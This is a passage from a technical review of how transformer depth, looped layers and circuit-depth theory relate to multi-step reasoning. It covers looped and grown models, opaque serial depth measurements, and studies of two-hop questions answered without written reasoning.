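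The middle layers start from random numbers and refine them using the input, so a low score after one run may mean only that the state is still close to its random start. It doesn't show that HellaSwag needs 36 or more sequential steps. An unlooped model gives a better idea of what a single pass can do. Geiping and colleagues trained one with the same number of parameters on the same first 180 billion tokens, and it scored 37.3% on HellaSwag. After the same tokens, the looped model scored 29.2% with one run and 48.8% with 32.

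The looped model also did better than its twin on GSM8K, scoring 9.0% against 1.8% under the less favourable scoring rule. In points, its lead was smaller on ARC-Challenge (2.2) than on SciQ (7.4), which tests recall, although Geiping and colleagues write that the advantage was especially pronounced on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge and smaller on SciQ. The looped model used about as much training compute per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that a comparison at equal training compute has yet to be done.

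They also tried letting the model stop looping once its prediction had nearly stopped changing. It stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more runs on questions about moral scenarios. The number of runs before the prediction settles is therefore a poor measure of how many reasoning steps a question needs.

### Longer chains with more loops

SanSi provides a cleaner test because it was fine-tuned to answer after every loop, so its answer after one loop is one it learned to give rather than the result of an interrupted computation. Gan and colleagues also used a "liar chain" task, in which they could set the number of steps. Each person in the chain says that another tells the truth or lies, and the model must decide whether the last one tells the truth. They trained the model on chains of up to 8 steps and tested it on chains of up to 16, with 120 questions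 for each length and three training runs.

A model holds a chain length if its accuracy is at least 75% at that length and every shorter one. SanSi held length 3 after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, so each additional run of the 24 layers added roughly three steps. On chains of 9 to 16 steps, accuracy was at chance after one loop and 72.6% after eight. On a second task, in which people swap objects, the length held rose similarly, from 2 after one loop to 9 after eight.

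The weights are the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that extra passes let this model follow longer chains. It doesn't show that 24 layers are limited to three steps. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with 32 layers and three times as many parameters, also reached length 3 on liar chains after the same fine-tuning, then length 5 after four times as many training steps. Its earlier limit was partly due to too little training, and the same could be true of SanSi's limit after one loop. Longer chains also mean longer texts, though even the longest had only 336 tokens.

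More loops help only within the range used in training. Running SanSi with 16 loops instead of 8 lowered its accuracy on the main set of questions from 72.0% to 70.1%.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, studied much smaller models that run a single layer repeatedly. In one task, the model must say whether a path connects two points in a network. An attention mask lets each point read only from its neighbours, so information can travel only one link per pass. Accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect when the number of passes reached the number of links in the path. This held for paths of up to eight links, although the training paths had at most five.

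The mask forces this relationship, so the result can't show how many passes an ordinary transformer would need. Without the mask, the relationship was looser. On questions about family relations with five links, the model answered 69.8% correctly after one pass and 81.7% after 12. On that task and one about nested logical expressions, ordinary models with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters matched the looped model or beat it by up to two points.

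Adding passes wasn't always enough in the path task either. The model failed on ten-link paths no matter how many passes it made, but a wider version solved 84% of them.

The mask also makes guessing detectable, because after one pass no information can have crossed a 12-link path. A model that uses the path should then be right about half the time, but models trained to give an answer after every pass were right 65–69% of the time. They had presumably learned a shortcut, such as guessing from the number of links in the network, and they then failed on ten-link paths even with enough passes. SanSi also trained an answer after every loop, but its accuracy on long liar chains was at chance after one loop, which suggests that it had no such shortcut there.

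### Models that grew during training

Kapl and colleagues also studied models that gradually grow to their full depth. Training starts with a few layers, and at intervals the researchers copy layers in the middle and insert the copies. Each copy has its own weights, so it can develop differently. The finished model has as many distinct layers as an ordinary one but needs only about 80% of the usual training compute, because it has fewer layers for part of training.

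The MIDAS training recipe duplicates a middle block of four layers, while LIDAS duplicates layers at the exact middle of the stack. The table compares both with ordinary training for models with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Loss on new text | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
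| MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.4 | 15.9% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.2% | 48.0% |

All three models have the same depth, width and number of weights, and they predict text about equally well, but LIDAS beats ordinary training by more than 13 points on reasoning primitives. The ordinary model's lower score therefore can't be due to 24 layers being too few, and it evidently learned to make less use of them for these tasks. The effect was much smaller in models with 360 million parameters, where LIDAS scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary training and MIDAS scored 1.6 points lower.

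The internal measurements agree with this. LIDAS and the looped models had higher depth scores than the ordinary model, which means they relied more on their later layers. When the researchers converted intermediate states into predictions, the ordinary model's accuracy on variable-tracking problems stopped improving at an earlier layer than in the other models. In both LIDAS and the looped models, the attention blocks' contribution rose and fell every four layers, which is the size of the copied or looped block. A finding that late layers add little may therefore reflect how the model reached its depth.

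Growing a model also seems to prepare it for looping. Repeating a middle block of a grown model at inference improved accuracy on some reasoning primitives by up to a factor of two, although the model had never been trained with a loop.

### Converting a pretrained model

Training a looped language model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have instead added a loop to an ordinary pretrained model and trained it further. Sukthanker and Cameron summarise three of these conversions. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2026) introduces the loop gradually into models of about 1 billion parameters over roughly 50 billion tokens, after which extra passes through the loop improve results on mathematics. *Encode, Think, Decode* (2025) loops a few middle layers during a late stage of pretraining, with about 50 billion tokens for its 1-billion-parameter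 model, and reports large gains in reasoning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) converts Qwen3-1.7B with 60 to 84 billion tokens. The looped model beat an unlooped model given the same additional training but trailed a larger ordinary model.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*, used only 3.1 billion tokens to convert Qwen3-1.7B. They compared nine ways of looping it, all with twice the compute of the unlooped model and the same training text. These are the average scores of four of the models on seven maths and coding tests:

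| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unlooped twin | 43.2 |
| Whole stack, run twice (Ouro's design) | 42.9 |
| Middle half, run three times (Geiping and colleagues' design) | 49.0 |
| Middle half, run three times, with Loop Residuals | 55.8 |

In the Loop Residuals design, looped layers can read directly from the outputs of the previous run instead of receiving only the latest state. This design beats the twin by 12.6 points, but running the same layers equally often with ordinary connections removes more than half of that lead. The benefit therefore depends on more than the number of passes, so a loop that fails to help may have the wrong design.

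Sukthanker and Cameron found no significant gain from loops in models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, but Zhao and colleagues report gains of 9.2 points at 4 billion, 8.6 at 8 billion and 5.5 at 30 billion. Differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues' loops doubled the compute, while Sukthanker and Cameron's added about a quarter. Zhao and colleagues also trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model on almost seven times as much text as Sukthanker and Cameron used in their longest fine-tune, and they tested different models from the Qwen family. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

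A successful conversion shows that a model can learn to use more passes, but not that the original model's behaviour depended on its number of layers, because the conversion changed the weights. Suppose an ordinary model fails at two-step questions, its converted version succeeds, and an unlooped copy with the same additional training still fails. The loop helped under that training, but the original might have had enough layers and never learned to use them for such questions. The comparison between LIDAS and ordinary training suggests that this can happen. If the original could already answer the questions, the conversion doesn't show which layers the original used.

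Even when a pretrained model converted to loop its layers outperforms its unlooped counterpart, it is still unclear how much more the model would gain from distinct layers. A researcher could test this by copying the looped block and training the deeper model on the same text, with each copy's weights updated separately. Earlier work has deepened pretrained models by duplicating layers in this way, a method called depth up-scaling. Adding such a model to a conversion study would complete the three-way comparison between unlooped, looped and deeper models without training anything from scratch.

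## Tasks whose required depth can be proved

Csordás and colleagues found that their depth score didn't rise with the difficulty of a problem. The models might use no more of their layers on hard problems, or the score might have failed to detect an increase. A positive control, where the researcher knows the right result in advance and a sound test has to find it, can distinguish between these explanations. For depth, the control is a task that provably needs more sequential steps than a shallow model can carry out. A shallow model should fail at the task however long it trains, and a model with only just enough layers should fail if one is removed.

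### Counting sequential steps

Complexity theorists, who study how much work a problem requires, use circuits to count sequential steps. A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, that act on the inputs or on the results of earlier gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The sequential depth, or circuit depth, of a task is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that performs it.

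Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. Doing them one after another gives a depth of 7, but a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two, which gives a depth of 3. The condition about size matters because, without it, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input would make almost any task shallow.

A transformer layer updates all tokens in parallel, with few sequential steps. Each update consists mostly of multiplications and sums. Theorists often model this computation as a circuit whose gates can count any number of inputs in one step. With such gates, a layer takes a fixed number of steps however long the text is, and so does a model with a fixed number of layers. The class of tasks that circuits of this kind can solve is called TC⁰.

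This argument requires a limit on numerical precision. A number with unlimited digits could hold the entire text, and a single operation on it could perform any amount of computation. The proofs therefore usually allow each number only a few more bits each time the text doubles in length.

In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it out as text, which is why chain of thought relaxes the limit on sequential steps.

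Many of these limits depend on conjectures that most experts accept but nobody has proved, such as the conjecture that some simple sequential tasks lie outside TC⁰. For most of the tasks below, "provably needs more depth" therefore means that the proof assumes such a conjecture.

### Eight steps in three layers

Suppose a prompt lists pointers between boxes in shuffled order: A to B, B to C, and so on up to H to I. The model must name the box reached from A after eight steps. If each layer follows one pointer, this takes eight layers.

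A faster method doubles the reach at every layer. Each box looks at the box it currently points to and copies that box's pointer.

| Stage | A points to | Steps covered | What A reads in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 1 | B points to C |
| After layer 1 | C | 2 | C points to E |
| After layer 2 | E | 4 | E points to I |
| After layer 3 | I | 8 | |

When A reads from E, E already points four steps ahead because it has been updating its own pointer too. Following k pointers this way takes about log₂ k layers, or ten for 1,000 steps. If k isn't a power of two, the model can combine jumps of different lengths, such as 4 and 2 for six steps.

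Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved a result of this kind for pointers hidden in a string of letters. Each letter points to whatever followed its last earlier occurrence. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b", because "b" followed the previous "a", and that "b" leads to "c" in the same way. A transformer can follow k such pointers with

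⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For eight steps this gives five layers. Three of them are doublings, and the other two find the pointers in the first place. Sanford and colleagues also give a conditional lower bound that grows with log k, and their trained models followed the same pattern.

If a five-layer model answers eight-step questions, a researcher who assumes one step per layer might therefore conclude that it has memorised the answers. The model could instead be doubling the number of steps it combines at each layer.

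Doubling works because every box has its own place in the prompt, where the model can update that box's pointer before it is needed. Doubling probably can't help with the earlier question about the birthplace of a book's author. The model stores those facts in its weights, and the prompt contains no token for the author where the model could look up the birthplace in advance.

### What the theorems assume

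Sanford and colleagues derive their more general results by comparing transformers to a network of machines that exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds of the network, and the network can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Known results about such networks therefore carry over to transformers. For example, a transformer can find which points of a graph are connected using a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between connected points.

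The matching lower bound relies on the conjecture that the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. The bound also requires the model's width to be small compared with D.

The proofs let each feed-forward block compute any function of a single token's state. This makes the lower bounds more convincing, since a real model should also be unable to do a task that such a powerful model can't do. But the positive results are less convincing, because a real feed-forward block may not be able to compute the functions a construction requires.

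Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Keeping track of five cups while someone swaps them around is a task of this kind. It looks as if it needs one step per swap, but a model can combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. For strings of n tokens,

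4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. This comes to 29 layers for 64 tokens and 33 for 65, so the formula guarantees that some 32-layer transformer can handle any string of up to 64 tokens. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which leaves out the rounding.)

A transformer with 18 + 2·⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. The construction that proves this also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Some of its attention heads can read later tokens, which most language models don't allow.

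Both constructions assume that a head attends only to the tokens with the highest score and splits its attention equally among tied tokens. They also let each layer select which parts of the state to read before normalisation. A transformer can solve both tasks by looping a fixed block of layers a number of times proportional to log n, so the added depth doesn't require new weights.

### Trained models on the cup task

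Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track rearrangements of five objects, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves. They measured the longest sequence over which a model stayed at least 95% accurate, and took the best of several runs for each shape. In one series, the width was 512 and the depth ranged from 6 to 24 layers. In the other, the depth was 6 and the width ranged from 128 to 1,024. The results fit two simple formulas:

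layers = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2·log₂(width) − 41.7

Doubling the sequence length takes about five more layers, close to the four in the theorem. Doubling the width adds only about seven moves.

Neither series holds the number of weights constant, but we can use the formulas to compare models of equal size. By the standard count, 24 layers of width 512 and 6 layers of width 1,024 both have about 75 million weights. According to the fits, the deep model can track about 313 moves and the wide one about 30. This is a much larger advantage for depth than in any of the parameter-matched experiments on language or mathematics. It is also the result a positive control should give, since the advantage appears on a task that should, in theory, need depth, and it grows with the number of steps.

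The width formula comes from only four widths, so it's risky to extend it far beyond them. Taking the best run is reasonable for finding out what a shape can learn, but it doesn't show how often training fails.

### When width can replace depth

Enough width can replace depth completely. Sanford and colleagues point out that if a token's state has at least as many dimensions as the text has tokens, one attention layer can collect the whole text in a single state. If the feed-forward block that follows can compute any function, the model needs no further layers. The obstacle for real models is that this block might have to be so large that it is close to a lookup table.

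Moderate increases in width don't have this effect. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model of fixed depth remains within TC⁰ if its width grows only as a polynomial of the text's length n, such as n² or n³. The same is true of a fixed-depth model that writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n. If the conjectures hold, neither is enough to solve the cup task at every length, whereas a number of layers proportional to log n is.

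*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020) considers the trade-off between depth and width in building larger models. At the time, developers were mostly adding width, and a model with 175 billion parameters was only four times as deep as BERT-Large, which had 0.3 billion. The paper predicts that when a network is shallow for its width, a shallower one can match it only by becoming impractically wide. It also predicts that past a certain depth, which depends on the width, adding width helps about as much as adding layers. These predictions concern the complexity of the relations a network can represent between parts of its input, so they don't contradict the results for tasks whose number of steps grows with the text.

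### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, apply circuit depth to real models to study how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing anything a person could read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable state. For an ordinary language model, they treat the text it reads and writes as interpretable and everything inside the network as opaque, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass.

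Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a function to one number. A neuron with four inputs therefore has a depth of 4, with one step for the multiplications, two for the sum and one for the nonlinearity. Attention over T tokens adds about log₂ T steps for each sum over those tokens.

Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so researchers count the steps in a circuit they know, which gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models and released a program that automates the count but gives values about 28% higher. Engels, McDougall and colleagues used the program on newer models in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

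| Model | Upper bound | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | By hand |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | By hand |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | Program |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | Program |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states count as interpretable | 23,571 | Program |
| DiffusionGemma, if they count as uninterpretable | 608,016 | Program |

These steps are far smaller than steps of reasoning. Most of them add up the products in matrix multiplications, so a bound of 4,490 doesn't mean that Gemma 3 1B could follow 4,490 pointers.

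The Gemma 4 26B A4B figure is also too high because the program counts sorting that only makes the computation more efficient. This model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, known as experts, and the sorting groups tokens by expert. Counting the sorting may be why the model has a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B.

DiffusionGemma is based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, but it generates text by starting with a block of random tokens and revising them all together over at most 48 rounds. Each round passes the current tokens and a vector for each position to the next round. If those states count as uninterpretable, the longest opaque path runs through all 48 rounds, and the bound is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the bound to about a third of that value.

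Engels and colleagues argue that the states are mostly interpretable. When they restricted each vector to information about the eight most likely tokens, the model did as well on benchmarks as before. Many of these tokens were guesses at the final text, although the lower-ranked ones were often hard to interpret. The computation is the same in both cases, so 23,571 and 608,016 differ only because of a judgement about what people can read.

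### A second way of counting

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for that judgement. In its measure, called NLS depth, a state breaks an opaque path only if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, and developers have not added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat the output as a different kind of data. Under this rule, DiffusionGemma's vectors are opaque however well researchers can decode them. An advantage of the rule is that developers can apply it before training a model.

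NLS depth also counts differently. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do the work of several in the earlier measure. Sheffield and colleagues obtain a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier 4,490. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only within one way of counting. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

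L · (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The formula shows why the number of layers is a good proxy for depth in standard transformers. With 2,048 tokens of context, the model in the first table above with 24 layers of width 1,024 has a depth of about 1,632, and the equal-sized model with 6 layers of width 2,048 has a depth of about 432. Their depths differ by a factor of 3.8, close to the factor of 4 between their layer counts.

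The number of layers is only a proxy for sequential computation, because "layer" has no fixed meaning. A designer might count normalisation as a separate layer or as part of another, and two layers can contain very different amounts of sequential work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two repeated normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But each works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any significant reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high NLS depth as a flaw in their definition. Even a correct count of sequential steps can therefore overstate how much reasoning a model can do.

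### From what a model could compute to what it learned

The theorems about what shallow models can't do are worst-case results. A model of a given kind must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or very long. For example, if most cup sequences in a test ended with an instruction that returned every cup to its original place, a model could get most answers right by looking only at the end.

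Some tasks look sequential but have a shortcut that works for every input. To tell whether a light is on after many flips of its switch, a model can count the flips and check whether the total is odd, without following them in order. The cup task is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Shortcuts that work only some of the time are also a danger, as when Chen's small looped models guessed.

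If the pointers never change, a model can memorise the result of eight steps as a single fact, so a good control uses new random pointers in every prompt. Every prompt should also list the same number of pointers, so that questions with more steps don't come with longer texts. The model should answer without writing anything first.

Even with such a design, the theorems rarely predict the exact point at which a shallow model should fail. A lower bound proportional to log k says that the required depth must eventually grow, but not whether two layers are too few for eight steps. The positive results are more useful for small cases. Since 32 layers are enough in principle for 64 rearrangements of five cups, a 32-layer model that loses track after 20 probably has some other problem, such as too little training. (The theorem's idealised attention makes this likely rather than certain.)

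An upper bound on a model's sequential depth limits what the model could compute in one pass, but the model may have learned to do much less. For example, Kapl and colleagues trained some models in the ordinary way and others by growing them gradually. At the larger sizes, the formula gives both kinds the same depth, although the grown models were clearly better at short reasoning tasks.

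## One behaviour under several controls: multi-step questions answered without written reasoning

To answer a two-hop question, a model has to combine two facts. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, it has to combine the fact that Tesla died at 86 with the fact that element 86 is radon. The intermediate result, 86, is called the bridge. Without a chain of thought, the model has to find the bridge and use it within one forward pass.

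Models often fail to answer two-step questions without written reasoning, even when they can recall both facts separately. They may have too few layers, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The second fact may be stored in layers before the one where the model computes the intermediate answer, the training data may have had too few examples of combining facts, or the model may lack the capacity to store the necessary information.

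### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on multi-step questions with written reasoning switched off. They built questions of up to six hops from Wikidata; a two-hop question might ask for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They left out chains with obvious shortcuts, and for questions answered from memory, they counted only those for which the model could supply each fact separately. Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

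The same models did far better when the prompt listed the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains. They answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop ones, but the best model answered only 29% of six-hop questions. The models evidently have enough layers for two dependent lookups when the facts are in the prompt. But retrieving a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding it in the prompt, so a shortage of layers could still explain the failures from memory. The family stories of Curth and colleagues state every relation in the prompt, so they are a poor guide to questions like the one about Tesla.

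Models sometimes fail multi-step questions even when the prompt contains the facts. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 points. The three large models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. A random guess would be right about 15% of the time. The two-link question is harder than following a chain, because the model must also exclude points with a direct link.

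Small models also struggle to combine facts they recall from memory. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models knew nearly every individual fact but combined only 11 to 14 of the 20 pairs, depending on the model and the wording. Wrong answers were typically the answer to the first hop, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests that the first lookup often succeeds and the second doesn't happen.

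We can't tell from commercial models which explanation is right. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that frontier models answer two-hop questions much better with a chain of thought than without, and that the gap may narrow as models grow. But developers rarely disclose these models' layer counts, widths or training text. A newer model may do better because it has more layers, because it is wider, or because its training text included a web page that mentions Tesla's age and radon together, which would turn two hops into one. The layers of open models are easy to count, but comparing those models raises the same problems as the leaderboard regression.

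### Hopping too late

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps inside models, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether describing Stevie Wonder, rather than someone else, increased the model's internal recall of him (the first step), and whether increasing this recall made the model use its stored information about his mother more (the second). For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step.

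Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. Since larger models usually have more layers, this is weak evidence that the second hop needs something besides more layers. The evidence is weak because the first hop might also end later in a deeper model.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, located the two steps in six models. They took a token's state at some layer, inserted it into an unrelated prompt that asks for a description, and checked what the model described. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge, John Lennon, appeared in early layers at the token "Imagine", and the answer, Yoko Ono, in later layers at the last token.

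The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable, counting only cases where the method could read it. The last two columns come from a further experiment, back-patching.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, questions answered correctly | Bridge, failed questions | Answer, questions answered correctly | Failures corrected by patching "Imagine" | Failures corrected by patching the last token |
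|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues propose that models fail when they find the bridge too late, because the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. They report that the bridge generally appears later on questions the model gets wrong. It does in four of the six models, but by more than two layers only in the Llama 3 models.

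Back-patching tests the idea more directly. The researchers record a token's state at a later layer, say 20, then run the same question again and insert that state at an earlier layer, say 8. The token goes through the layers in between a second time with the bridge already in its state, so back-patching is a form of layer repetition for a single token.

Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the questions that the models had failed despite knowing both facts. These rates are generous because a question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, chance would correct 39% of failures in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. Real combinations aren't independent, which would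 lower these figures, but the size of the reduction is unknown without a control. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since only some combinations work.

In Llama 2 13B, patching at the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as the explanation predicts. A fair test would choose the layers first and then use new questions. It would also insert states from unrelated questions equally often, to measure how many answers an arbitrary disturbance corrects.

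Even a high success rate in such a test wouldn't show that the models have too few layers. Back-patching gives the state more layer passes, but it also returns the state to the layers that hold the facts. If the models fail because of where the facts are stored, a deeper model would do better only if its additional layers also held the right facts.

### Learning each fact twice

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested whether models get around this problem by storing facts in two places. They used an earlier estimate that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per weight. They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million weights on facts about invented people, each of whom had 17 relations to other people, such as a mother or a boss, and four other properties.

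A model can answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" in at least three ways, which need very different amounts of storage. With 1,000 people, each relation takes about 10 bits to store, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. Counting only the relations, the requirements are roughly:

| Method | Bits | Weights, at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and use it for either hop | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Store each fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 340,000 | 170,000 |
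| Store the answer to every two-hop question | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues expected models to use two copies because an ordinary forward pass can't return to the earlier layers after the first lookup. Of the three methods, using two copies fitted the measured capacity best. With a chain of thought, the models were more efficient, and their capacity approached the level predicted for one copy.

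The measurement is imprecise. On single facts, the models stored about 1.6 bits per weight instead of 2, and the capacity curves for two-hop questions bent in ways that the theory doesn't predict. Tests on new questions gave better evidence. Every fact appeared in training as a simple question, such as "Who is Bob's mother?", but this didn't make it available for a second hop. Without a chain of thought, models could answer new combinations of facts only if each fact had already appeared in the required position of a two-hop question.

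Most of these models had four layers. Models with 12 layers showed a similar but less regular trend, so the extra layers didn't remove the need for a second copy. But the researchers had tuned the training only for the shallower models. They also trained classifiers to read the bridge from the models' states, and these failed even for models that could answer new questions. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence that a model skipped the first hop.

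Limited capacity can cause failure in small models. In one set of runs with only four relations, models filled their capacity with memorised two-hop answers and never learned to combine facts, although combining them would have taken less space. A general shortage of capacity is less plausible in large models. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold 140 billion bits, and Johnston and colleagues don't claim that real language models run out. A large model may have space for a second copy of a fact but lack one because training never favoured storing it.

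With a chain of thought, the model can look up each fact in a separate forward pass. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives constructions in which a single layer is then enough for any number of hops. Without one, the same approach needs either a much wider feed-forward block or embeddings whose size grows as R^k · log N, for k hops, R relations and N entities. With 16 relations, each further hop would multiply the embedding size by 16.

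### The same number of passes with shared weights

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the number of layer passes from the position of the facts. They trained an 8-layer model on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used 95% of the facts, and the other 5% appeared only as single facts, so the model learned them without being trained to combine them.

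The model answered new questions perfectly when it had practised both facts. Late in training, it also improved on questions where it had not practised the first fact. When it had not practised the second fact, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained.

The researchers then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. Each token still passed through eight layers, but these had only four distinct sets of weights. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose to 97% if the first fact was practised and 84% if it wasn't. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, it was 79% and 66%, respectively.

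Eight passes were therefore enough for these questions, and the original model failed for another reason. It also had enough room for the facts, since its layers could hold about 113 million bits by the 2-bit estimate, and two copies of all 40,000 facts would take less than 1 million. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output, but not to look up unpractised facts. They also found that training only the upper layers on those facts, presented as internal states instead of words, improved the results a good deal without any new two-hop questions.

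How the model represents the bridge matters, as well as where the facts are stored. The first layer receives the embedding of a person's name when the name appears in the text, but if the model has to work out the name, the later layers receive a state that may look quite different. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's state after layer 5 with the state after layer 1 when the bridge's name is in the text. The cosine similarity was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

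Looping doesn't always make the two forms compatible. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer learned its training facts and questions perfectly but was unreliable on new combinations. The bridge was available before the second loop, and the same layers could recall every fact in a single loop, so where the facts are stored can't fully explain the failures. *DiscoLoop* therefore tests whether making the bridge's state more like a word embedding helps.

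Extra passes can help when they all use the same weights. The recurrent models in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), trained from scratch, learned to combine stored facts. Running them for more iterations let them handle more hops, although too many iterations limited their accuracy on the hardest questions. This is evidence that sequential steps matter, but it comes from a design in which every pass can reach every fact.

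### Facts learned apart and together

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on invented facts. They wrote 693 triplets, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing", and phrased each question in 30 ways. For 450 triplets, the fine-tuning data also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and they used the two-hop questions as a test.

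Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was at chance. The facts were invented, so the combined answers couldn't have been in the pretraining data.

If each fact sat at a random depth, the first would come before the second about half of the time, so a model limited only by order should get about 50% of questions right. The researchers then tried to put the first fact in earlier layers than the second. They trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts using only layers 0–12 and on the second facts using only layers 12–24, then trained all layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy without a chain of thought stayed near chance.

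Order alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The test is imperfect, because training in stages also weakened the model's recall of single facts, but the result fits the idea that the bridge has the wrong form. When layers 12–24 learned where Hay was born, the name Hay was in the text. They never learned to find the city from a state in which the model had worked out "Hay" from "Russ's spouse". Balesni and colleagues suggest such a mismatch. They also trained the model to represent the bridge at layer 10, but this worked only for bridges in the training questions.

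Models did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But success with a shared document may not involve two steps, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing if they occur together.

The most convincing positive result came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it could succeed only when it recalled both facts, it combined them correctly in about three in ten of those cases.

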